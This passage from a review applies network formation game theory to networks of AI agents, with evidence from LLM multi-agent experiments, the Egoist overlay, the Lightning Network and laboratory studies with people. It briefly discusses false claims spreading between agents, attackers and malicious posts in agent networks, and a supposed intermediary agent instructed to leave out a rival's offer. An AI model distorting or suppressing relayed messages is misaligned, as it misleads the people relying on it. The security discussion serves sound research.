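In the complete networks, though, each extra partner added fewer tokens as the network grew. An agent used about 6,000 tokens with three partners, 23,000 with 49 and 26,000 with 99. That is about 370 tokens per extra partner over the first increase and only about 60 over the second. These figures are rough because Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once.

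Overhead can also move in the other direction. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents developed web applications, and token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination overhead grew relative to the benefit of extra agents. The difference may arise because agents developing software have to exchange much more than a vote.

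Messages also take time. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) gave agents limited real time, so communicating, waiting and replanning left less of it for the task. An agent that receives a message may stop to revise its plan, and the others can't act until every agent has a plan. A message between two agents can therefore delay the whole group. Jackson and Wolinsky's model of researchers, in which a new project slows down existing partners, fits this better than a game in which a link burdens only the player that forms it.

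### Whether shorter routes help

How much distance matters depends on the task. In AgentsNet's colouring task, each agent has to choose a different colour from its neighbours, so it needs no information from farther away. With 100 agents, the success rate was 98% in the small-world network and 97% in the scale-free one. In the matching task, where neighbours have to pair up, 50 agents had a success rate of 68% in the scale-free network but only 24% in the complete one. (The complete network also had fewer rounds, so its extra links may not be to blame.)

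To isolate the effect of distance, researchers need networks with equal numbers of links. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) used such networks in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, which repeated a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts with language models in place of people. Sixteen agents searched a grid of 101 by 101 squares for 15 rounds. Each square had a hidden payoff of up to 100, and each agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The eight networks all had 24 links, but the average distance between agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps.

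Mason and Watts found that people earned more in networks with shorter distances. Under the default instructions, distance had no clear effect on what the language models earned. Almost all their first choices were the centre square (7,677 of 7,680), so they initially had nothing to learn from each other. He et al. then added a sentence telling the agents to make their first choice at random. After that, each extra step of average distance lowered the average payoff by 1.37 points, or about 2.3 points between the networks with the shortest and longest distances. Adding the sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points.

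The effect of distance had disappeared by the last round, even with random starts. The agents copied each other heavily. After the first round, 86% of their choices were within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people. Once they were all searching the same area, a shorter route brought them little new information.

These results are closer to the model of Alaa and colleagues, in which a partner is valuable only for information the agent doesn't already have, than to the connections model, in which a partner at a given distance is always worth the same. The experiment by He and colleagues used a single model, gpt-oss-120b, with one set of instructions. The neighbours were assigned, so the experiment doesn't show how language models would choose partners. But an owner in this experiment would have gained more from the extra sentence than from moving to the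 best of the eight networks.

### What survives a relay

The connections model multiplies a benefit by δ at each step. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same pattern for a yes-or-no vote that agents pass along a chain. If each step preserves a fraction γ of the vote's bias towards the right answer, a fraction γ^L of the original bias remains after L steps. With γ = 0.9, 59% remains after five steps.

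Real relays don't always lose information at a constant rate. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents relay work briefs containing 12 facts each through six steps, using one of five formats that ranged from free prose to JSON, a structured data format. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61% to 82%.

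With JSON, the small model lost 20% of the facts at the first step, when it converted the brief, but only about 5 percentage points more over the next five steps. In the connections model with δ = 0.8, a direct link brings 0.16 more benefit than a two-step route. If benefits instead declined with distance as the facts did with JSON, the difference would be only about 0.01, and agents would have little reason to add shortcuts.

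A chain that relays messages accurately also relays their errors. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there after the remaining three steps in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

Intermediaries lose much more content when they have to edit what they receive. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), even the strongest model tested, GPT 5.4, scored below 60% after 100 editing steps. Losses slowed over time but didn't stop for any model. Newer models may do better, but an agent that summarises or reworks messages is probably a much worse intermediary than one that only forwards them.

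How accurately agents pass on messages also depends on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original instructions told the agents to pass it on "as accurately as possible", and without that phrase the meaning drifted significantly faster. When intermediaries have different owners, each owner writes its own agent's instructions and might prefer that the agent leave out a rival's offer. None of these experiments gave an intermediary a reason to distort messages, so their results may be too optimistic for networks of competing firms.

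### When extra links spread errors

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares the benefit of hearing more opinions with the risk of spreading mistakes. Suppose each agent is right 65% of the time on its own, then takes a majority vote of its answer and its neighbours'. If the answers are independent, the agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

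Suppose a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average, and a third of these exposures lead the neighbour to adopt the error. With 16 neighbours, a mistake spreads to 0.12 × 1/3 × 16 = 0.64 other agents on average and tends to die out. With 30 neighbours, it spreads to 1.2 and can keep growing. If two thirds of exposures led to adoption, a mistake would spread to 1.28 agents even with 16 neighbours, so no network could be both accurate enough and safe from growing errors.

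This reasoning assumes that an extra link doesn't weaken a sender's existing links. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its partners, a new mistake spreads to the same number of agents on average, however many links there are. The first assumption fits Chen and colleagues' links better, because every receiver gets the full reply.

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3, one of which started with a false claim. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 of the first agent's neighbours adopted the claim directly from it, so the direct spread grew in proportion to the number of links. The final spread grew less regularly, from 20% of the other agents with two neighbours each to 33% with either four or five. The final figures come from only 12 tasks, and six agents can't show much about large networks.

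Star networks are the social optimum in many network formation games, but their hubs can spread errors quickly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) finds that errors soon spread to most reachable agents in networks with many links or a central hub. But a hub can also check what it forwards. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) finds that groups with a verification step contain errors better than groups whose agents work independently.

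Removing links also limits helpful influence. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that introduced right and wrong answers into networks of agents. Both had less influence when there were fewer links. In another study it covers, which placed one attacker in each network, chains did better on factual questions and complete networks did better on mathematics. The best number of links therefore depends on the task as well as the threat.

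### How one designer finds a good network

A designer who owns all the agents can search for the best network directly. The simplest approach is to prune a dense network. Liu and colleagues describe AgentPrune, which learns which links help with the task and deletes the rest. A related method, AgentDropout, decides in advance which agents will take part in each round.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, generate a new network for each task:

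1. They run various standard networks on sample tasks and record the accuracy and token use of each.
2. They use these records to train a model that predicts how well a network will perform.
3. They train a diffusion model on the networks that did well. It turns random noise into a network step by step, much as image generators produce pictures.
4. For a new task, the prediction model guides each of these steps towards networks with a higher expected score.

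This method reached 94.1% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.5% for a single model. Chen and colleagues instead try many networks on each training task, keep those that give the right answer, and use the smallest of them as examples for their generator. This reduced token use by about 17%.

The method closest to a network formation game is role-aware scheduling. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each of three agents has a role and decides in every round whether to communicate and with whom. Compared with an earlier method, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with one language model and 6.2 with another, and token use fell by about 15% and 14%. Each agent makes its own decisions, but training gives all of them the same reward, which is the team's score minus a penalty for the tokens it uses. A change that raises one agent's reward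 therefore raises everyone's. This makes the shared reward a potential function, so agents that change links one at a time to raise their reward can't cycle back to an earlier network, a guarantee that agents with separate owners don't have.

All these methods combine accuracy and cost into a single score. They can estimate the social optimum only if that score equals the sum of the owners' payoffs. They also don't check whether any owner would want to change the network. In the six-agent example from the connections model, a perfect search would return the star, but the hub would then break it up.

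A search can also miss the best network. Before Li and colleagues published their method, a researcher might have taken the earlier method's results as the optimum and so underestimated the losses from self-interest.

### Building a network under attack

Owners can respond to the risk of harm by adding protection as well as cutting links. Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization*, study a game in which players can buy both links and protection. A player can open a link alone, but the link carries benefits and risks both ways. Once the network has formed, an attacker picks one player. If that player is unprotected, the attack destroys it and every player connected to it by a path of unprotected players. A survivor's benefit is the number of players it can still reach, including itself, and every player pays for the links and protection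 it bought.

Suppose 100 players form a star, a link costs 2 and protection costs 3. Each outer player pays for its own link, and only the hub buys protection. The attack destroys one outer player. An outer player survives with probability 98/99 and can then reach 99 players, so its expected payoff is 98 − 2 = 96. The hub's payoff is 99 − 3 = 96. The hub buys protection out of self-interest, because without it the attack would destroy the hub and everyone else. An outer player wouldn't buy protection, because it would pay 3 for an expected gain of only 1. The star is therefore an equilibrium. Its total payoff is 9,600, compared with 9,802 for the same links with no attacker and no protection.

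The empty network is also an equilibrium at these link costs, because a first link costs 2 and connects a player to just one other. Its total payoff is only 99. The gap between this total and the best possible one widens as the number of players grows, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

Equilibria with at least one link and one protected player are much better. For several types of attacker, Goyal and colleagues prove that these networks are connected. The networks also have at most 2n − 4 links when the number of players, n, is at least 4. A tree connects n players with n − 1 links, so the threat of attack can lead players to add spare routes, but the total is always less than twice that of a tree.

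Goyal and colleagues showed that, with n players, the total payoff in these equilibria is at least n² minus a loss that grows like n^(5/3), for an attacker who picks an unprotected player at random or destroys as many players as possible. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, lowered the maximum loss to one that grows like n, the same rate as without an attacker. For 1,000 players, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the maximum loss from 10% of n² (100,000 out of 1,000,000) to 0.1% (1,000 out of 1,000,000).

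The new bound also covers attackers who try to minimise the players' total payoff, and a broader class who put even more weight on breaking up large groups. But Doubez and colleagues construct an attacker it doesn't cover, who keeps the total payoff as low as in an empty network, even in equilibria with links and protected players. This attacker does more damage than one who always picks the most harmful target, which is possible because players take the attacker's rule into account when they decide which links to build.

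These results probably make networks of AI agents look safer than they are, because protection in the game never fails, whereas a filter for malicious instructions can miss some. Goyal and colleagues describe a model by Blume et al. in which players can't buy protection and benefit only from direct partners. In that model, an infection can spread widely once the network has enough links. The best network stays slightly below that threshold, but stable networks end up slightly above it, where payoffs are very low, because each player accepts a little more risk for its own benefit and ignores the risk it adds for others. This model becomes more relevant as protection becomes less reliable.

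### Which game fits which link

Real links differ in who can open them and in what they carry.

| Link | Who must agree | Who bears the cost | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public post or agent card | Only the reader | Mostly the reader | Bala and Goyal's one-way flow |
| Calling an open service | Only the caller | The caller, which waits and may pay a fee, and the service, which does the work | Goyal and colleagues' attack game |
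| An authenticated handshake between two agents that don't relay for others | Both sides | Both sides | The version with benefits from direct partners only, or the researchers' model if time is short |
| An authenticated handshake with an agent that relays for others | Both sides | Both sides, with extra work for the relay | The connections model, with payments to the hub |

The one-way flow model predicts a cycle only if agents republish what they read. If they don't, reading a post brings only what its author knows, and each decision to read can be considered separately. The attack game doesn't fit this case because the link carries harm, such as a malicious post, only from author to reader.

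An open service fits that game better, because a caller can connect without permission and either side can infect the other. The network creation game is also a reasonable approximation if the service forwards messages and charges callers for its work. If the service is free, callers have no reason to limit how much work they request, and each new caller may slow down the others.

Pairwise stability is the right test for authenticated links because they need both agents' consent, as with the handshake in Pilot Protocol, a network for AI agents. The cases in the last two rows of the table can look identical on a map of links, so researchers also need to know whether agents forward what they receive.

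A link can also change type. When an open service starts to require a login, its owner can refuse connections, even if the owner only wanted to stop a few callers from overloading its agent. The bilateral results then apply instead of the unilateral ones, and their worst cases are less efficient.

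## Software networks whose nodes choose their own links

Programs chose links for separate owners long before language models existed. Researchers have modeled two such networks as games and also measured them. In Egoist, a research system from 2007 and 2008, programs recomputed their best links once a minute. In the Lightning Network, which carries Bitcoin payments, thousands of owners each decide where to connect for their own reasons.

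### Choosing k neighbours

Egoist is an *overlay network*, in which ordinary computers on the internet forward each other's traffic. Each node may open only k links, because the work of monitoring links between all n nodes would grow with n². Smaragdakis, Laoutaris and colleagues model how nodes choose these links as the *selfish neighbour selection* game in *Selfish Overlay Network Creation and Maintenance*. A node's cost is the sum of its delays to all other nodes, each weighted by that destination's importance to the node. Links run one way, as in the bounded-budget game.

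A node finds its best response from the routes among the other nodes, ignoring its own current links. Suppose six other nodes form a one-way ring from 1 to 6 and back to 1, each step has length 1, and k is 2. If the node links to 1 and 2, its distances to the six are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 16. If it links to 1 and 4, they are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 12. The first step of every route has the same length whichever neighbour it leads to, so the node only has to minimise the total distance from its neighbours to the other nodes. This is the *k-median problem*, which also arises when placing k warehouses to minimise the total distance between customers and their nearest warehouse. If links have different delays, the node has to count the first step too.

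The k-median problem is NP-hard, so Egoist's nodes start with a set of neighbours and keep swapping them as long as that helps. In tests, this method came within 5% of the optimum.

In simulations with 15 and 50 nodes, repeated best responses reached a stable network after a few rounds. Its total cost was close to a lower bound for any network. The order of moves changed which stable network formed, but the total cost stayed about the same. In theory, best responses can cycle endlessly when nodes have unequal preferences, but this did not happen in the simulations.

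### What happened on PlanetLab

In *The EGOIST Overlay Routing System*, Smaragdakis, Lekakis and colleagues (2008) ran Egoist on 50 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide test network. Thirty were in North America, 11 in Europe and the rest elsewhere. Each node reconsidered its links every 60 seconds, at a different time from the others, so on average one did so every 1.2 seconds. Several copies of the system, each with a different rule for choosing neighbours, ran at the same time so that they faced the same internet conditions.

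With two links per node, average delays under the simpler rules were three to five times as long as with best responses. With five links, best responses still cut the delay almost in half. A fixed pattern of links did worst. Linking to the nearest nodes worked better than linking at random when nodes had few links, but worse when they had slightly more, because nearest neighbours provide few shortcuts to distant parts of the network.

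A *full mesh*, in which every node links to every other, had only 30% less delay than the network formed by best responses with two links per node, although the mesh used 2,450 links instead of 100. With four links per node, the difference almost disappeared. Since no two-link network can beat a full mesh, the selfish two-link network's delay was at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times that of the best two-link network. This ratio is much better than most of the theoretical guarantees, but it describes one network under ordinary conditions, not the worst equilibrium.

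The nodes never stopped rewiring. The rate fell quickly at first and then held steady, at a higher level when nodes had more links. Smaragdakis and colleagues expect real systems to keep rewiring because delays and loads keep changing. When nodes switched only if they would save more than 10%, they rewired far less and the delay hardly increased. If owners of AI agents find it a nuisance to change partners, they would unintentionally apply a similar threshold.

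No hub formed either, and incoming links were spread fairly evenly over the nodes. A star was impossible because its hub would have needed links to all 49 other nodes. AI agents that can handle only a few partners may likewise fail to form the stars that many games predict, even if their owners respond to incentives as the theory assumes.

In another test, nodes could choose how many links to have. Each node's objective was to reach every other node within 125 milliseconds using as few links as possible. They started with five random neighbours each, 250 links in all. Within 35 seconds, they met the target with 121 links. Thirty-five nodes had two links, 12 had three and three had five.

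Nodes performed well even when they prioritized different destinations. The researchers replayed a recorded game of Quake III, a shooting game, with 100 computer-controlled players spread over 25 nodes. Each node gave more weight to nodes whose players were close to its own players in the game. More than 90% of updates arrived within 200 milliseconds, compared with 60% to 70% under the other rules.

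### Departures, cheaters and newcomers

To measure performance as nodes left and rejoined the network, Smaragdakis and colleagues averaged the inverse of each node's delay to the others, counting an unreachable node as zero. They took the pattern of departures and returns from PlanetLab records. Best responses again did better than the simpler rules, and also better than a hybrid rule under which each node devoted two of its links to maintaining a shared ring. If the network split, the next node to reconsider its links had a strong incentive to reconnect it.

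The hybrid rule performed best only when nodes joined or left about as often as some node reconsidered its links, roughly every 1.2 seconds. The ratio between these two rates is what matters. If 50 firms each review their agents' partners once a year, a review happens about once a week, so one arrival or departure a week would already be fast. At that rate, it might be worth reserving some links to keep everyone connected.

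Egoist nodes report the delays of their own links to everyone, so a node can exaggerate them to discourage others from sending traffic through it. When one node reported twice the true delays, its costs and everyone else's barely changed. The same was true when up to a third of the nodes exaggerated their delays, even with only two links per node. The experiment didn't include nodes that refuse to forward other nodes' traffic. An AI agent's owner would probably be more tempted to have it refuse than exaggerate, because the owner pays for every message the agent processes.

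Selfish nodes can also help others. The project's page, *Selfish Neighbor Selection*, says that non-selfish newcomers to a network of mostly selfish nodes get near-optimal performance from "naive wiring strategies". In the detailed results, a newcomer that linked to the nearest nodes did almost as well as one that played a best response, but a newcomer that chose at random or followed a fixed pattern did not. Smaragdakis and colleagues explain that routes inside the selfish network were already so short that the delay to the newcomer's own neighbours mattered a lot. A newcomer could therefore skip the best-response calculation, but it still had to measure delays to find the nearest nodes.

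A newcomer had more to gain from a best response when everyone else had linked to their nearest neighbours. Such a network has few shortcuts, and the simple rules were unlikely to find good ones.

Selfish linking worked well in Egoist partly because all nodes had the same kind of goal, short delays, and any node could use a shortcut that another had opened. The nodes also forwarded traffic for free, had a map of the whole network, and ran a program written to play best responses. An advertising agency's AI agent normally doesn't share its contacts or contracts. Egoist is therefore good evidence that best responses can work in a changing network, but not that separately owned AI agents will play them or that the result will be as good for everyone.

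### The game behind payment channels

Lightning's nodes do charge for forwarding payments. Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, can process only about seven transactions per second. Lightning lets two users avoid recording every payment there. They pay a blockchain fee to lock money in a joint account, called a *payment channel*, and exchange signed updates that record how much of it each owns. A user can also pay someone they share no channel with by sending the money through intermediaries, each of which takes a small fee.

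*Payment Networks as Creation Games* (Avarikioti, Scheuner and Wattenhofer, 2019) defines each node's cost as the price of the channels it opens, plus the fees it pays and the cost of any payments it makes directly on the blockchain, minus the fees it earns. The fees cancel out when all nodes' costs are added up, so every connected network without loops is a social optimum.

Suppose 1,000 nodes each make ten payments to every other node, and opening a channel costs $10. If one hub opens all the channels and charges 0.2 cents for each payment it forwards, it spends $9,990 and earns about $19,940. The hub in the connections model lost money on every link unless others paid it, but this game includes fees that compensate the hub.

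An outer node could compete with the hub by opening channels to the other 998 outer nodes, which would cost $9,980. It would save about $20 in fees and take half of the hub's business among those nodes, worth about $9,950. The total gain is just short of the cost, so the star is stable. At a slightly higher fee, the rival would make a profit. The same calculations give the following equilibria for other fees.

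| Fee per intermediary | A network that is stable |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2 cents | Star |
| About 0.2 to 0.3 cents | Two hubs, each with channels to all outer nodes |
| About 1.0 to 1.1 cents | Ten such hubs |
| Above $1 | Complete network |

A chain is stable only if the fee is zero. If nodes can set their own fees, competing hubs undercut each other until forwarding is free, leaving them no reason to maintain so many channels. Networks with several hubs are therefore unstable, but the star remains stable if its hub charges a fee just below the level that would attract a rival.

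Avarikioti, Heimbach and colleagues (2019), in *Ride the Lightning*, use a more general cost:

(channels the node opens) + b × (pairs of other nodes whose payments bypass it) + c × (intermediaries between it and all other nodes).

Here b reflects the value of fees earned and c the burden of fees paid, both relative to the price of a channel.

| Network of n nodes | Social optimum | Nash equilibrium |
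|---|---|---|
| Complete | c above b + 1/2 | c above 1, where it is the only one |
| Star | c between b and b + 1/2 | b(n − 3)/2 + c at most 1, for n of 4 or more |
| Chain | c below b | Never, for n of 6 or more |
| Ring | Not the optimum in large networks | Never in large networks |

The star is optimal and stable when both of its conditions hold. For competitive fees, the paper suggests c = 1/n and b = 1/(2n). With 100 nodes, these fees make b(n − 3)/2 + c about 0.25, well below the limit of 1, so the price of stability is 1. But other equilibria may exist, and the proven upper limit on the price of anarchy in this range grows in proportion to n.

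Both models assume that everyone pays everyone else equally often. *Lightning Creation Games* (Avarikioti, Lizurej and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that nodes with more channels receive more payments. A node's payoff is the fees it earns minus the fees it pays and the cost of its channels, which now includes what the locked money could have earned elsewhere. In this model, the star is stable if payments are concentrated enough on the best-connected nodes and channels are expensive enough relative to the fees at stake. Chains and large rings are never stable. The assumption about payments is plausible for large shops, but it favors the star because it makes having many channels attract payments, when a shop can be popular with only one channel.

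### How close Lightning is to a star

*Decentralizing the lightning network* gives figures for a Lightning network of 18,133 nodes, which can be compared with a star of the same size.

| Measure | Lightning | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 76,725 | 18,132 |
| Average distance | 3.65 steps | 2.00 steps |
| Longest distance | 12 steps | 2 steps |
| Channels whose loss would split the network | 8,560 | 18,132 |
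| Clustering (how often a node's partners are linked to each other) | 0.12 | 0 |

A network of several hubs, each with channels to every outer node, doesn't match Lightning either. Four such hubs would use about as many channels as Lightning had, but would put every node within two steps of every other.

By May 2026, Lightning had 17,438 nodes and 41,080 public channels, according to Spark's *State of the Lightning Network in 2026* (2026). That is 2.4 times as many channels as a star needs, compared with 4.2 times in the table. The lower ratio does not show whether the network has hubs, since a chain, which has none, has as few channels as a star.

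Lightning has many hubs. Zabka et al. (2024) found that the top 5% of nodes handled most payment routes, according to *Topological and Temporal Stability Analysis of the Lightning Network* (Valko and Marx Gómez, 2025). In a network of the size reported in May 2026, 5% would be about 870 nodes. Inequality in how many routes pass through each node, measured by the Gini index, also rose by more than 15 points between 2019 and 2021. So the games correctly predict that a small share of nodes does most of the forwarding, but Lightning doesn't match them if we read them as predicting a single hub.

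It is harder to tell whether the network has settled. Valko and Marx Gómez compared 336 snapshots from January 2019 to July 2023, spaced about five days apart on average, and found that an average of more than 90% of nodes and channels remained from one snapshot to the next. At a rate of 90%, only about half would remain after a month if none returned. The set of players also changes, which these games don't allow for. Kraus, who works with an archive of the network's announcements, reports that the number of nodes grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022 and that many operators then shut their nodes down.

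*An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) argues that measurements of growing centralisation strongly support the game-theoretic prediction. But its picture of a network with a few hubs comes from a simulation of preferential attachment, which also produces hubs.

Valko and Marx Gómez (2026), in *Shared Channel Capacity and Node Lifetime*, studied 35,481 nodes and found that older nodes tended to have more money in their channels, mainly because they had more channels. This link between age and size doesn't settle the matter either, because it could result from preferential attachment or from a game in which successful hubs keep operating. A better test would use changes in Bitcoin's transaction fee, which is part of the price of a channel. If that price rises while forwarding fees stay the same, the first Lightning model, unlike preferential attachment, predicts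 fewer competing hubs.

Limited funds are one likely reason Lightning has no single hub. The two models from 2019 assume that nodes have unlimited funds to lock in channels. In May 2026, the average public channel held about 0.12 bitcoin. A hub that had a channel of that size with every other node, and provided half the money in each, would have to lock up about 1,040 bitcoin, a fifth of the network's total. Owners' motives are another likely reason. The models assume that owners care only about fees and channel costs, but a real owner may want privacy, or may dislike central hubs on principle and keep a node that loses money. Companies that run AI agents probably care more consistently about profit, so these games may predict their links better than they predict Lightning's.

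Some owners may not choose their nodes' links at all. Avarikioti and colleagues note that most software for such networks suggests that new nodes connect to a trusted peer or a hub. These suggestions can greatly change the network. *Decentralizing the lightning network* compares three versions of the network with 5,000 more nodes, each using a different rule to recommend partners. When the rule favoured nodes that lie on many routes, the top 1% of nodes owned 40% of the network. With a rule designed to spread connections more widely, they owned 27%, and the number of channels whose loss would split the network was 1,321 instead of 10,736. AI agents may come with similar default lists of partners, in which case a hub could reflect one software developer's choice more than the incentives of the agents' owners.

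## Laboratory experiments in which people form networks

Outsiders can only guess at the costs and motives of Lightning node owners. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the price of each link and pays the players real money. If the predicted network doesn't form, either people play differently than the theory predicts or they care about more than the money.

Callander and Plott's *Networks* (2002) reports the first experiments they knew of in which people form networks. In each of twelve sessions, six people at the California Institute of Technology repeatedly chose whose information to pay for, under Bala and Goyal's one-way rules. Groups often settled on one network, but some never did and lost much of what they could have earned. When a group did settle, Nash equilibrium predicted the final network better than efficiency or the seating order did. However, players didn't simply play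 best responses. Some seemed to give up short-term profit to show others which links to choose.

### Cycles but no stars

*It's all about Connections* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2003) tested both of Bala and Goyal's games on 160 students in Zurich. Groups of four played five rounds together, and each student played in three groups in turn. All four players chose their links at the same time. Players received 10 for themselves and 10 for each other player they could reach, at any distance.

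| Flow and link cost | Strict equilibrium | How often it formed | Any Nash equilibrium | Groups in equilibrium that stayed there next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 5 | Cycle | 41% | 48% | 93% |
| One-way, 15 | Cycle or empty network | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| One-way, 25 | Cycle or empty network | 59% | 59% | 100% |
| Two-way, 5 | Star whose hub pays for every link | Never | 31% | 42% |
| Two-way, 15 | Empty network | Never | 9% | 11% |

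In the one-way game, people learned. The share of groups in equilibrium rose from 13% in the first round to 83% in the last.

A star is harder to agree on because one player has to be the hub. At a link cost of 5, the hub would earn 25 and everyone else 40. But the difficulty of agreeing on a hub can't be the whole explanation, because groups that had already found an equilibrium in the two-way game usually left it. Falk and Kosfeld think people dislike unequal payoffs. The more a player's payoff differed from the others', the more likely that player was to change links in the next round, even after controlling for whether the player's last choice had been a best response.

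Those players may also have been gambling that the hub would pay for their links. Suppose each outer player in a star earns 25 after paying 15 for its link to the hub. An outer player who drops its link earns only 10 if nobody reacts, but 40 if the hub pays to restore it. Both explanations predict that the people who pay for links will be the ones who keep changing them.

About a third of the two-way networks still had the highest possible total payoff. Any network that connects four people with three links achieves that, no matter who pays for the links or whether the network is stable.

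### A hub worth linking to

*In Search of Stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) tested whether differences between players make stars easier to form. Groups of six played 30 rounds of a two-way game in which benefits fell with distance. An ordinary partner was worth 16 directly and 12 at two steps, and a link cost 24. With these payoffs, a star whose outer players pay for the links is both an equilibrium and the social optimum. The hub earns 80 and each outer player earns 40. Yet when all six players were identical, none of the 210 networks that formed was an equilibrium.

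Other groups had one player who paid only 7 per link, one player who was worth twice as much to the others, or one of each. The next table shows the share of networks in the last five rounds that were stars.

| Group | Everyone knew who was different | Only the different players knew |
|---|---|---|
| Six identical players | 6% | Not applicable |
| One player with cheap links | 17% | 27% |
| One valuable player | 75% | 83% |
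| One of each | 95% | 60% |

Few stars formed in the first five rounds in any group, so people had to find them by trial and error. In the groups with one valuable player, the theory allowed a star around any player, but every star in the last five rounds had the valuable player as its hub.

Goeree and colleagues suggest that cheap links helped so little because a hub that pays for its own links can drop some and wait for the outer players to replace them, which it can't do when the outer players pay. Unequal payoffs don't explain the difference, because the gap between the hub and the other players is similar in both stars. A hub that pays for all of its cheap links earns 45 and the others 64, while a valuable hub earns 80 and the others 56.

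In the groups with one player who had cheap links and one valuable player, the social optimum is a star in which the player with cheap links pays for every link, for a total payoff of 429. When everyone knew who was who, people nearly always formed a star around the valuable player instead, for a total of 377. So players nearly always settled in an equilibrium, as predicted, but their total payoff was 12% below the optimum.

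### Linking to the most popular player

Students in Zurich had to draw each network by hand to see how they were connected. Caria and Fafchamps (2019), in *Can People Form Links to Efficiently Access Information?*, made the calculation much easier. They had 483 farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra play in groups of six. The farmers took turns opening one link each, which they could later change once. A board displayed the network and how many others each player could reach. At the end, a farmer drawn at random won 100 rupees, and so did everyone who could reach him. The best response was therefore to link to the player with the highest number on the board.

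About half of the farmers' choices (51%) were best responses, including some first moves, where any choice is a best response. A cycle formed in about 10% of sessions. On average, farmers reached 65% as many other players as they would have in a cycle. In simulations, that figure was 96% when everyone played best responses and 52% when everyone linked at random, so the farmers' result was closer to random linking than to best-response play.

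About 30% of choices were neither best responses nor consistent with a wish to help badly connected players, and roughly two thirds of those were links to the player whom most others had already chosen. With one-way flow, this is often a poor choice, because a player whom three others read may not read anyone. In another simulation, replacing these links with best responses raised efficiency by 25 percentage points.

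### Ten players and fifty

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, let people change their links at any moment instead of in rounds. They recruited 240 people in Valencia for each game, in four groups of ten and four groups of fifty. Each group played its game once for practice and five times for pay, in six-minute sessions. The first minute was for experimenting, and earnings depended on the network at a random moment in the remaining five minutes.

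Players received 10 for themselves and 10 for each person they could reach. In the two-way game, the benefit of reaching someone shrank by 10% with each step. A link cost 20 in groups of ten and 100 in groups of fifty, so a link to someone with no other links always cost more than it returned. The theory allows the empty network in both games, the cycle in the one-way game, and the star in the two-way game.

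To find out which of these to expect, Choi and colleagues simulated best-response dynamics, starting from random networks with one to three links per player. One randomly chosen player at a time made the best single change by adding, cutting or switching a link. In the one-way game, more than 99% of 240 runs ended in the cycle or the empty network, and nearly all of those ended in the cycle. In the two-way game, all but one of 240 runs ended in a star. When the simulations started from the networks that people had built by the end of the first minute, they always reached the cycle or the star within 100 seconds, so people had plenty of time to reach them too.

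The next table describes the networks that people had formed in the last 30 seconds.

| Average | One-way, 10 | One-way, 50 | Two-way, 10 | Two-way, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff, as a share of the optimum | 91% | 37% | 88% | 81% |
| Players in the largest connected group | 93% | 52% | 92% | 96% |
| Links per player | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Steps between connected players | 4.2 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
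| Players at a best response | 86% | 80% | 68% | 54% |

The large one-way groups had the lowest total payoff, although 80% of their members were playing a best response. Only 54% of members were doing so in the large two-way groups, but their networks were more than twice as efficient.

This is possible because a cycle is fragile. If one of fifty players in a cycle cuts their link, the cycle becomes a chain, in which players reach only half of the others on average, and the total payoff drops to 39% of the optimum. If one outer player leaves a star of fifty, the total is still 96% of the optimum. A cycle of ten is nearly as fragile, but it has fewer players who can break it. If each player has the right link 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten have it 82% of the time and all fifty only 36%.

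### A rule that fits the mistakes

Choi and colleagues then looked for a simple rule that would reproduce these results. Under this rule, each player has a 10% chance of acting in any two-second period. A player who acts usually plays a best response, but sometimes picks one of the available changes at random or links to whoever has the most links. They chose the probabilities so that simulated networks matched the real ones in the number of links, the number of connected players, and how unequally the links were spread.

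| Game | Best response | Random change | Link to the most connected player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 10 players | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| One-way, 50 players | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Two-way, 10 players | 76% | 22% | 3% |
| Two-way, 50 players | 80% | 16% | 4% |

At these rates, a group of ten in the one-way game makes a random or hub-seeking move about every 30 seconds, which leaves time to repair the cycle. A group of fifty makes a hub-seeking move about every two seconds, in addition to random moves.

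In the two-way game, linking to the hub of a star is usually the best response, so the rule counts it as a best response rather than as hub-seeking. The low figures for hub-seeking in that game therefore don't mean that people avoided hubs. Only the one-way game separates the two motives, and people in that game seem to have mixed best responses with something close to preferential attachment.

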